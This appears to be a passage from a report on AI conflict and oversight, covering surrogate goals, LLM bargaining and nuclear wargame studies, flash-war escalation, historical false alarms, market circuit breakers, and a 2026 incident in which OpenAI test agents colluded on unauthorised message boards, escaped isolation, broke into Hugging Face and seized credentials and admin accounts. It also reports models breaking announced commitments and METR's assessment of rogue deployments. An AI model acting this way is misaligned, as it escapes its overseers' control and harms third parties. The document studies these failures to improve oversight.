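The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on a different remedy, the safe Pareto improvements in DiGiovanni's agenda of April 2026. These make conflict less harmful without changing what anyone demands. In symbols, let p be the strategies that the parties would otherwise have used, f a change to those strategies, and uᵢ the payoff to party i. The change is a safe Pareto improvement if

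uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

for every party and for every p in some set of possible strategies. The parties do not have to agree on what is fair, so two systems with different definitions of fairness could still use one.

Suppose A and B are bargaining over the values of an AI system that will succeed them both. A demands a 50 per cent share. B demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. They could keep these demands but agree that, if bargaining fails, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. That may still end badly, but it is better for both than doomsday. They might go further and agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat, in which champions fight in place of their armies, as a historical precedent.

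A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later developed the more general theory.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. To give Alice a reason to switch, Bob could make his agent slightly more likely to give in to the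 harmless threat. Alice also has to believe that the agent has this goal.

Parties may still have reasons not to adopt such schemes. In the claims example, suppose conflict gives each side 0 and the two sides find a way to raise that to 20. If they keep claiming 60 a third of the time, each gains about 2.2 on average. But if they respond to the milder conflict by claiming 60 half the time, the gain disappears. Each side therefore needs some assurance that the other will not raise its demands. DiGiovanni suggests that a party might have to make the same demands it would have made if the other had not taken part. The other side may then need to verify what its rival would have done in a situation that never arose.

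Parties might also insist on different improvements, which would give them something new to fight about. DiGiovanni and others (2024) identify conditions under which every party would choose to take part in the same improvement, but the results assume that the parties commit independently and have particular beliefs about those who refuse. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards. It gives efficient ways to decide in some cases whether an improvement exists, but shows that the problem is computationally hard in others.

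Letting rivals read each other's code would help with verification, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that it might also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

Finally, an early mistake could rule these schemes out. DiGiovanni imagines developers who, as a precaution, forbid their AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. This is one reason to study the problem now rather than leave it to later AI.

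### How current models handle threats and commitments

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas. A model succeeded if it was as likely to give in to the money-burning threat as it had originally been to the ordinary one.

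Just explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Training the model further on suitable examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate prompts, so that the model detected a money-burning threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and then responded without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 5 percentage points.

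This shows that surrogate goals are technically feasible in simple cases, where a model can only give in or refuse, but not that a real opponent would believe the model had the goal and switch to the harmless threat. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also years out of date. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, and the researchers had to instruct them not to.

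Newer models seem fairly moderate when they bargain. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. When models from different companies divided a prize, their average demands were mostly between 32 and 51 per cent of it, so two typical demands together would exceed the whole prize only slightly, if at all. Twenty of the models also took very few risks.

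Models do worse when the stakes sound realistic. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 379 versions of the game of Chicken based on possible AI disasters. On average, the models reached an outcome with the highest combined payoff 77 per cent of the time, with individual scores ranging from 36 to 92 per cent. Across all the games in the study, changing the rules improved results by up to 31 per cent, and adding a mediator helped most.

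A commitment can win concessions only if the other side recognises it as one. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models each formed a private plan, publicly announced what they would do, and then acted. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which made payoffs unequal in all ten rounds. The same model could keep its word every time in one game and break it almost every time in another. When models broke their word, they had usually planned to. Two governments that relied on different models could therefore misread each other's commitments, even if both models announced them openly.

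In these experiments, the researchers largely decided when the models had to choose, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would rush to commit itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes early work on a closely related question, whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but reports that very limited staff capacity is limiting the programme.

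Even a reassuring result might not hold for later models. Affonso found that cooperation in games such as the prisoner's dilemma fell from 50.3 per cent in one small OpenAI model to 1.5 per cent in a later one, while it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent across several generations of Google's models. Cooperation in these games did not predict how much a model demanded in bargaining, so demands may be more stable. But a system that judged its rival by an earlier version could still be badly wrong about how likely the rival was to back down.

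## Escalation faster than people can intervene

If an AI system misjudges its rival, people may still be able to correct it before anything terrible happens, unless events move too fast. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and author of two books on military AI, raises the possibility that automated forces could interact so quickly that they escalate in ways people would struggle to control. He calls this a "flash war", by analogy with flash crashes such as the one that briefly sank American share prices in 2010.

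### How a flash war could unfold

Suppose two countries patrol a disputed strait with armed drones, and each has programmed its drones to answer force with equal force. A software fault makes one country's drone jam the radar of a drone from the other. The second drone classifies the jamming as preparation for an attack and fires a warning shot. The first country's drones classify the shot as an attack and fire back. Others nearby join in, and each reply triggers the next. The commanders learn of the fighting only when their drones stop transmitting. Neither government chose to fight, and nearly all the drones worked as designed.

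Small errors are enough to cause escalation. Suppose each side overestimates the force used against it by 10 per cent, then responds with what it believes is equal force. Each reply is 1.1 times as strong as the last, so the 49th is more than 100 times as strong as the original incident. At one reply every two seconds, this takes 98 seconds. At one reply an hour, it takes about two days, and the two governments would probably have spoken by then. The errors cause the escalation in this example, but its speed determines whether people have time to stop it.

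Caution on one side might be enough to stop escalation. If one side's replies are 10 per cent stronger than the attacks they answer, and the other side deliberately makes its replies 10 per cent weaker, each full round multiplies the force by 0.99 and the exchange slowly dies out. But a government may not want its rivals to know that its military always responds with less force than it receives.

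According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans about "hyperwar", in which combat becomes too fast for people to keep up. Competition could then make governments feel they have to hand control to machines, even though people might lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end a war.

### Fast weapons, fast decisions and hasty approval

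Discussions of flash war often conflate several reasons why people might have too little time to respond. One reason, which has existed for decades and does not depend on AI, is that weapons travel quickly. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can take much less.

Automated decisions are a separate problem from fast weapons. In the drone example, even slow weapons could escalate the fight before commanders could intervene, because the drones would respond without waiting for a human order. Governments can do more about automated decisions than about weapon speed, since they can program a delay or require a person's permission, although a drone that waits may lose.

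A person can also have full authority over a decision and still be unable to use it well. In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, worry about a similar problem at higher levels of command. If officials came to rely on an AI adviser and carried out its proposals with minimal deliberation, the adviser could effectively be in charge, even in a crisis that lasted weeks. Making officials wait before they act would not help much if they had no independent way to check the advice.

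CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* similarly distinguishes two dangers. Fast autonomous weapons could escalate a fight by accident, and defence planners could rely on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect. Experiments with language models mostly concern the second danger, though people often cite them as evidence of the first.

### Wargames before 2026

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the few wargames about machine speed. In this RAND game, people played governments in a future East Asian crisis with widespread autonomous forces. The speed of these forces led to escalation that the players had not intended. To signal resolve, players also changed how much autonomy their systems had, much like a driver throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken. But the game's rules and referees determined what the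 autonomous weapons did, so the result mainly shows how informed people expected such weapons to behave.

Rivera and colleagues replaced the human players with language models. In each game, eight copies of one model each governed a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day, the copies exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Another model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident at all.

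All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and most did so even when unprovoked. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. It also describes a 2025 study that found similar tendencies in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes in violation of a supervisor's commands.

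However, escalation depends heavily on the instructions the models are given. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) made two simple, non-technical changes to the game designed by Rivera and colleagues that substantially reduced escalation. Careful operators may therefore be able to limit escalation by their own systems, but they could still face a rival's system without knowing its instructions.

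### Models and experts in the same crisis

It is hard to interpret a model's escalation without knowing what people would have done in its place. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same crisis to models and to 214 national security experts, who worked in 48 teams. The players advised a US president about a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, they learned that the weapon had misfired and killed some of the militia, and had to plan a response.

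GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models were no closer to the experts on this measure. Some of the differences were toward restraint. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon pick targets.

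Expert teams that chose de-escalatory actions in the first move of a crisis still chose aggressive ones in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4, 85 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. The experts' figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so the gap with GPT-4 could easily be chance.

The models also simulated team discussion poorly. Their simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when they were instructed to argue before reaching agreement, so a president who asked such a model for a range of opinions would have got only one. Describing all the advisers as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they chose. All three models are now old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected the quality of discussion to improve.

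### Payne's nuclear crises

The most prominent recent experiment is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, three of them between copies of the same model.

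On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the more escalatory option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nine games had no deadline before turn 40. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won by then, the side with more territory won. Six of these games ended well before the deadline.

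Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Nuclear-level actions made the opponent back down only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Times it reached the "tactical use" level or higher | Times it reached all-out nuclear war |
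|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 of 14 | 2 |

The last two columns include games in which a model played itself, counting each side separately.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. Its opponents had often come to treat its threats as bluffs. Gemini's output raised the possibility that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted that it would only make another threat. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) presents the deadline effect as one of the most policy-relevant findings, because a test without a deadline might have made the model look safe.

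Accidents also escalated the games. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps, and never lowered it. At 10 per cent each, 20 such choices have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one accident, and 86 per cent of the games had at least one. The opponent saw only the more violent action and could not tell whether it was intended. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from accidents, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In one of GPT-5.2's wars, the model had chosen several battlefield strikes, which it described as "strictly limited", and the software turned them into an attack on cities.

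This is fairly close to the misreading in a flash war. It is perhaps the most useful part of the experiment because it shows that models can mistake an accident for a deliberate move, although Payne chose how often accidents happened.

### What the scoring rewarded

The headline figure needs several qualifications. The more escalatory side gained territory, so escalating could help a model win. Some scenarios encouraged escalation more strongly, including one that told the models that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction" and that success required decisive nuclear action. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stakes from those without, so we cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Payne acknowledges this, and also that 21 games are too few for robust statistics.

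"Tactical nuclear use" may also be too strong a description of some choices. The category covers every option that scored at least as high as a limited nuclear strike, including two threats against cities. Claude once justified such a threat by saying that it stayed "below actual nuclear use", but the choice would still count as tactical nuclear use in Payne's tally.

However, the rules did not force players to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about the credibility of alliances, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side escalated beyond a statement that it was considering nuclear weapons. The models' behavior therefore contributed to the escalation, though how much is disputed.

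*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes escalation by models to their training data. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. A model trained on these texts would learn a distorted picture of how leaders think in private. The paper also argues that researchers can use games between models to learn about the models, but can learn little from them about nuclear crises that people control.

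League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation by AI players in war games comes from the games themselves. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute and let them set their own aims and describe any move they liked. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

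They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to have refuted him. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. More runs alone would not be enough, because a thousand runs of a biased model only measure the same bias more precisely. Language might also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether another language's cultural associations could strengthen restraint.

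If League and Dawson are right, this is only partly reassuring. A military is quite likely to give its AI a goal such as holding a territory, and real crises have deadlines. But a military could also give its AI the goal of avoiding nuclear war, and people would review the plan.

None of the games between models measured how quickly people could step in, because no people took part and each turn took as long as the software needed. In real nuclear command, officers can also ask for confirmation, refuse an order or be frightened. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that militaries already use such systems for advice. The experiments are most relevant to that use, and they suggest that the same model can give very different advice when somebody changes the goal or adds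 a deadline.

Matlin's *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) argues that no wargame using language models should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case for its safety. One reason is that a model refereeing a game can make it more violent by how it describes the results. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to look for failures in models that might influence decisions.

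### Railway timetables in July 1914

Long before computers, critics accused governments of building military systems they could not stop. In 1914, the European powers planned to move millions of soldiers by rail, and each general staff feared falling a few days behind its rivals. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that these plans turned a diplomatic crisis into a war that no leader had really decided to fight.

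The German plan fits his argument best. Other countries could mobilise and then wait, but Germany's plan required troops to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days, before the army had finished assembling. The German chancellor apparently learned about this part of the plan only on 31 July. Russia had ordered general mobilisation the day before. Germany gave it 12 hours to stop, and declared war on 1 August.

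But leaders did interrupt military plans that were already under way. On 29 July the Tsar cancelled a general mobilisation he had just approved, after a telegram from the Kaiser, and his ministers needed most of the next day to change his mind. On 1 August a diplomatic report led the Kaiser to believe that Britain might stay neutral, and he ordered a halt in the west. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, protested that nobody could improvise a new deployment for a million men. The order went out anyway, and a small German unit that had already entered Luxembourg withdrew. The advance resumed that night because the report had proved false. The general in charge of the railways later wrote a book arguing that he could have redirected the armies.

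The political scientist Marc Trachtenberg rejects Taylor's account in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*. He argues that the leaders understood that general mobilisation meant war, so they were making a choice when they ordered it. The historian Fritz Fischer went further, arguing that German leaders had been willing to bring about a major war to gain power in Europe. On either view, the timetables made waiting riskier, but the leaders still made the decision.

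The outbreak of war in 1914 is a poor precedent for a flash war. Twelve days passed between Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and Britain's entry into the war. Governments exchanged dozens of messages in that time, so they had long enough to respond, but they responded badly. The crisis better illustrates the danger that political leaders will not know what their own plans commit them to. An automated force could obey an order to halt much faster than the Kaiser's army did, but only if its designers had provided for such an order and somebody knew when to give it.

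### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

False alarms in nuclear warning systems show more directly how people act when they have only minutes. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers alerted bomber and missile crews. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Meanwhile, staff checked the satellites and radars directly and found that they had detected nothing.

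On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust. As Rodriguez recounts, protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the launch to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm. He did not trust the new system, ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles.

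| Alarm | Time before a real missile would have landed | Time people took to reject the warning | How they did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Up to about 30 minutes, less for missiles from submarines | Roughly six to eight minutes | They compared the display with the original sensors |
| September 1983 | About 30 minutes | About five minutes | Petrov judged the warning implausible |

These times leave less margin than the half hour suggests, because other steps must fit into it too. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that a president at that time would have had only three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A check that took eight minutes could therefore have used up time the president needed.

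Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed on the warning, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war that night. Still, he was useful because he departed from procedure. A system that had learned the procedure perfectly would have passed on the alarm, though a better one might have recognised that the signal was reflected sunlight.

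No false alarm has yet led to a nuclear war, but there have been too few serious ones to learn much from this. If there had been ten, each with the same chance of causing a war, that chance could still have been as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

### Whether automation could give people more time

Leaders can leave decisions to people even when engineers could automate them. In the early 1980s, Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic system, known as the Dead Hand, that would retaliate after an attack had killed the country's leaders. They instead built Perimeter, which reportedly left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. Its supporters argued that a leader who was sure of being able to retaliate had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. A partly automated weapon may therefore have given people more time to think, though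 this depended on the officers and sensors working properly after a nuclear attack.

AI could also speed up analysis without speeding up the decision. If a better system had taken two minutes instead of eight to reject the 1979 warning, officials would have had six more minutes for everything else. Peters (2026), in *AI in the nuclear fight?*, supports using AI to understand how a crisis might escalate, but says that responsible governments cannot let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

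Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could amplify people's mental blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. Summaries that each take a minute to produce save an official no time if there are forty to read. Johnson considers AI advice fundamentally destabilising when it replaces human empathy, intuition and critical thinking.

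Rivals can also cancel out the time that AI saves. If better analysis saves one country six minutes but its rival's missiles now arrive six minutes sooner, the country has no more time to decide than before. Officials who do gain time may consider an attack more carefully without becoming more likely to reject it. Faster analysis seems most reliably useful for checking whether an attack is happening, because that question has a factual answer that independent sensors can confirm. It is much less clear that faster advice helps officials judge an opponent's intentions.

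### Official policy

Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decisions about nuclear use. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In 2023, members of the US Congress introduced a bill to require human oversight of nuclear launches, according to Rivera and colleagues. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No inspection regime verifies these promises, and a country would struggle to tell whether a rival had kept them.

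Governments have been more reluctant to accept international rules. In late 2025, a large majority in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, but the United States and China did not.

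Policy on conventional weapons allows machines more autonomy. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Most new autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials. Some defensive systems are exempt, including those that protect bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one.

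This exemption has a sensible reason, because a base that waited for permission to defend itself might not survive. But it applies where people have the least time to correct a mistake. Two rival bases with such defences could be close enough to fire on each other's aircraft. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches would not prevent that exchange, though it might stop a leader from responding with a nuclear weapon.

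## How long overseers take to notice and act

Stock exchanges record trades to a fraction of a second, so their records show unusually precisely how fast automated systems can go wrong and how fast people can stop them. Two failures in American markets, in 2010 and 2012, ended very differently, largely because an automatic stop was already in place before the first.

### A five-second pause and a 45-minute fault

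At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The firm had set its software to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, high-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and then passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the firm's software sold faster. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

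The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because the waiting orders could have pushed the price outside a preset range. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.

The pause worked without anyone having to understand the crash. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. Nearly five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to it by placing orders he meant to cancel. People still dispute how much his orders contributed.

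The pause covered only that contract, and some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes. By 3 p.m. investors had made over 20,000 trades at prices that differed by more than 60 per cent from those moments earlier, including a few at a cent or less. The exchanges had no common automatic pause for single shares, and they cancelled these trades after the market closed.

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had no working way to stop its automated trading when a server malfunctioned in 2012. The firm installed new trading software that summer, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, that server began sending orders without registering that other traders had already filled them. Over the next 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

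According to the SEC, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. Once trading started, staff could see that something was wrong but could not identify the cause. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

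Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account that held the unwanted shares, but no software enforced it. The positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

A prearranged stop can therefore act far faster than people can, without anyone diagnosing the fault. But someone has to foresee that kind of fault and set the stop to trigger on it. In November 2010 the SEC had adopted a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls against errors like Knight's, and Knight became the first firm it penalised for breaking the rule. An exchange also has an advantage that rival militaries lack, because it can pause every buyer and seller at once, and a five-second wait harms hardly anyone.

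### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fullest record of people responding to AI agents that have exceeded their instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet and without some of the safeguards it uses in its products. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

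The agents were not supposed to communicate with each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

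OpenAI gave more than a thousand transcripts to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's own response, so most of the dates for that response come from OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing |
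| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that they need not stop it |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software service until it failed | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed testing on 7 July |
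| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nothing |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their network access |
| 16 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37 |
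| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and blocked the test |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced its role |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know of its own part in the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out after its staff discovered some Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because somebody had used them in the attack.

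Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported on 25 July that OpenAI had not noticed the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and called the FBI. An OpenAI spokeswoman alleged "several inaccuracies" but did not identify any when Reuters asked. A month later, OpenAI's own report gave much the same order of events.

### Which stage took longest

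OpenAI took much longer to notice the problem than to respond to it. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July, and OpenAI received the alert that led to its response a little over eight days later. It began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert, before it had discovered the connection with Hugging Face, which took about a day.

OpenAI's main problem was that it did not understand the earlier signs. One team had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet in late May. That left a response window of about 45 days to prevent the break-in, but OpenAI took about 54 days to begin the response that stopped the agents. Its staff noticed suspicious activity again on 27 June and 5 July, and each time dealt with something narrower than the real problem. The staff who investigated the June alert found the message board, but according to OpenAI,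 the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or grasp what communication between the agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Earlier action might not have prevented the attack, because the test that led to it didn't begin until July. But agents were already using the first message board when OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the attack, and OpenAI believes the training reinforced this kind of behaviour. If people had understood the activity in May, they would at least have had reason to change the training.

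The agents' speed still mattered once they were inside. They went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They posted the first stolen passwords on their message board 26 minutes after obtaining them, so a one-hour response time would have been too slow to keep those passwords secret. At OpenAI, in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test, agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. Staff deleted the account about eight hours after the agents created it.

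Fast systems are also harder to monitor. Sources told Reuters that OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. At Hugging Face, several security tools detected parts of the attack, but nobody put the signals together while it was happening, and most of it took place over a weekend, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. It had to run an openly available model on its own computers because commercial models could not distinguish the investigators from attackers and had refused to help.

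The speed of the machines seems to have mattered less than how long staff took to understand what was happening. OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If staff had then taken five and a half hours to begin stopping the test, as they did on 19 July, they would still have begun most of a day before the break-in. But this is the company's own estimate, and it improved its monitoring after learning what to look for.

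### Acting before anyone understands

If understanding is usually the slowest step, overseers could save a lot of time by acting before they understand an incident, and they may have to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months. Even the number of agents took a while to establish. Reuters described a single agent in July, and a month later Wijk and colleagues counted about 700.

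On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. Its monitoring system is supposed to alert them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert is serious and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on software that would end a test if nobody answered the alert.

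A rule of pausing after every alert could be hard to keep to. Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 runs a day and wrongly flags one in 10,000, giving staff ten false alarms a day. If a real emergency happened once every 100 days, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, and someone who dismissed every alert would almost always be right. Pausing every time would be worthwhile only if a missed emergency did more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a pause. That is plausible for an attack on another company and very likely for anything irreversible. But the staff who answer alerts notice the disruption from each pause immediately and may never learn of a disaster it prevented.

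### Agents that run without permission

The agents that attacked Hugging Face took forbidden actions during a test that OpenAI had started. It would be more serious if agents set up operations that nobody had authorised, which they could do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the organisation's first assessment of this risk, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

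METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. But the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

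This METR assessment, published in May 2026, did not estimate how many days or weeks such agents could last, but its conclusion suggests that this would depend on how soon people start looking. The events of the next two months are consistent with that. Agents used unapproved message boards for much of May to July, and set up a new one two days after OpenAI had rebuilt the service that held the first. Once OpenAI began a determined investigation, its staff disabled 311 file stores that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts within hours.

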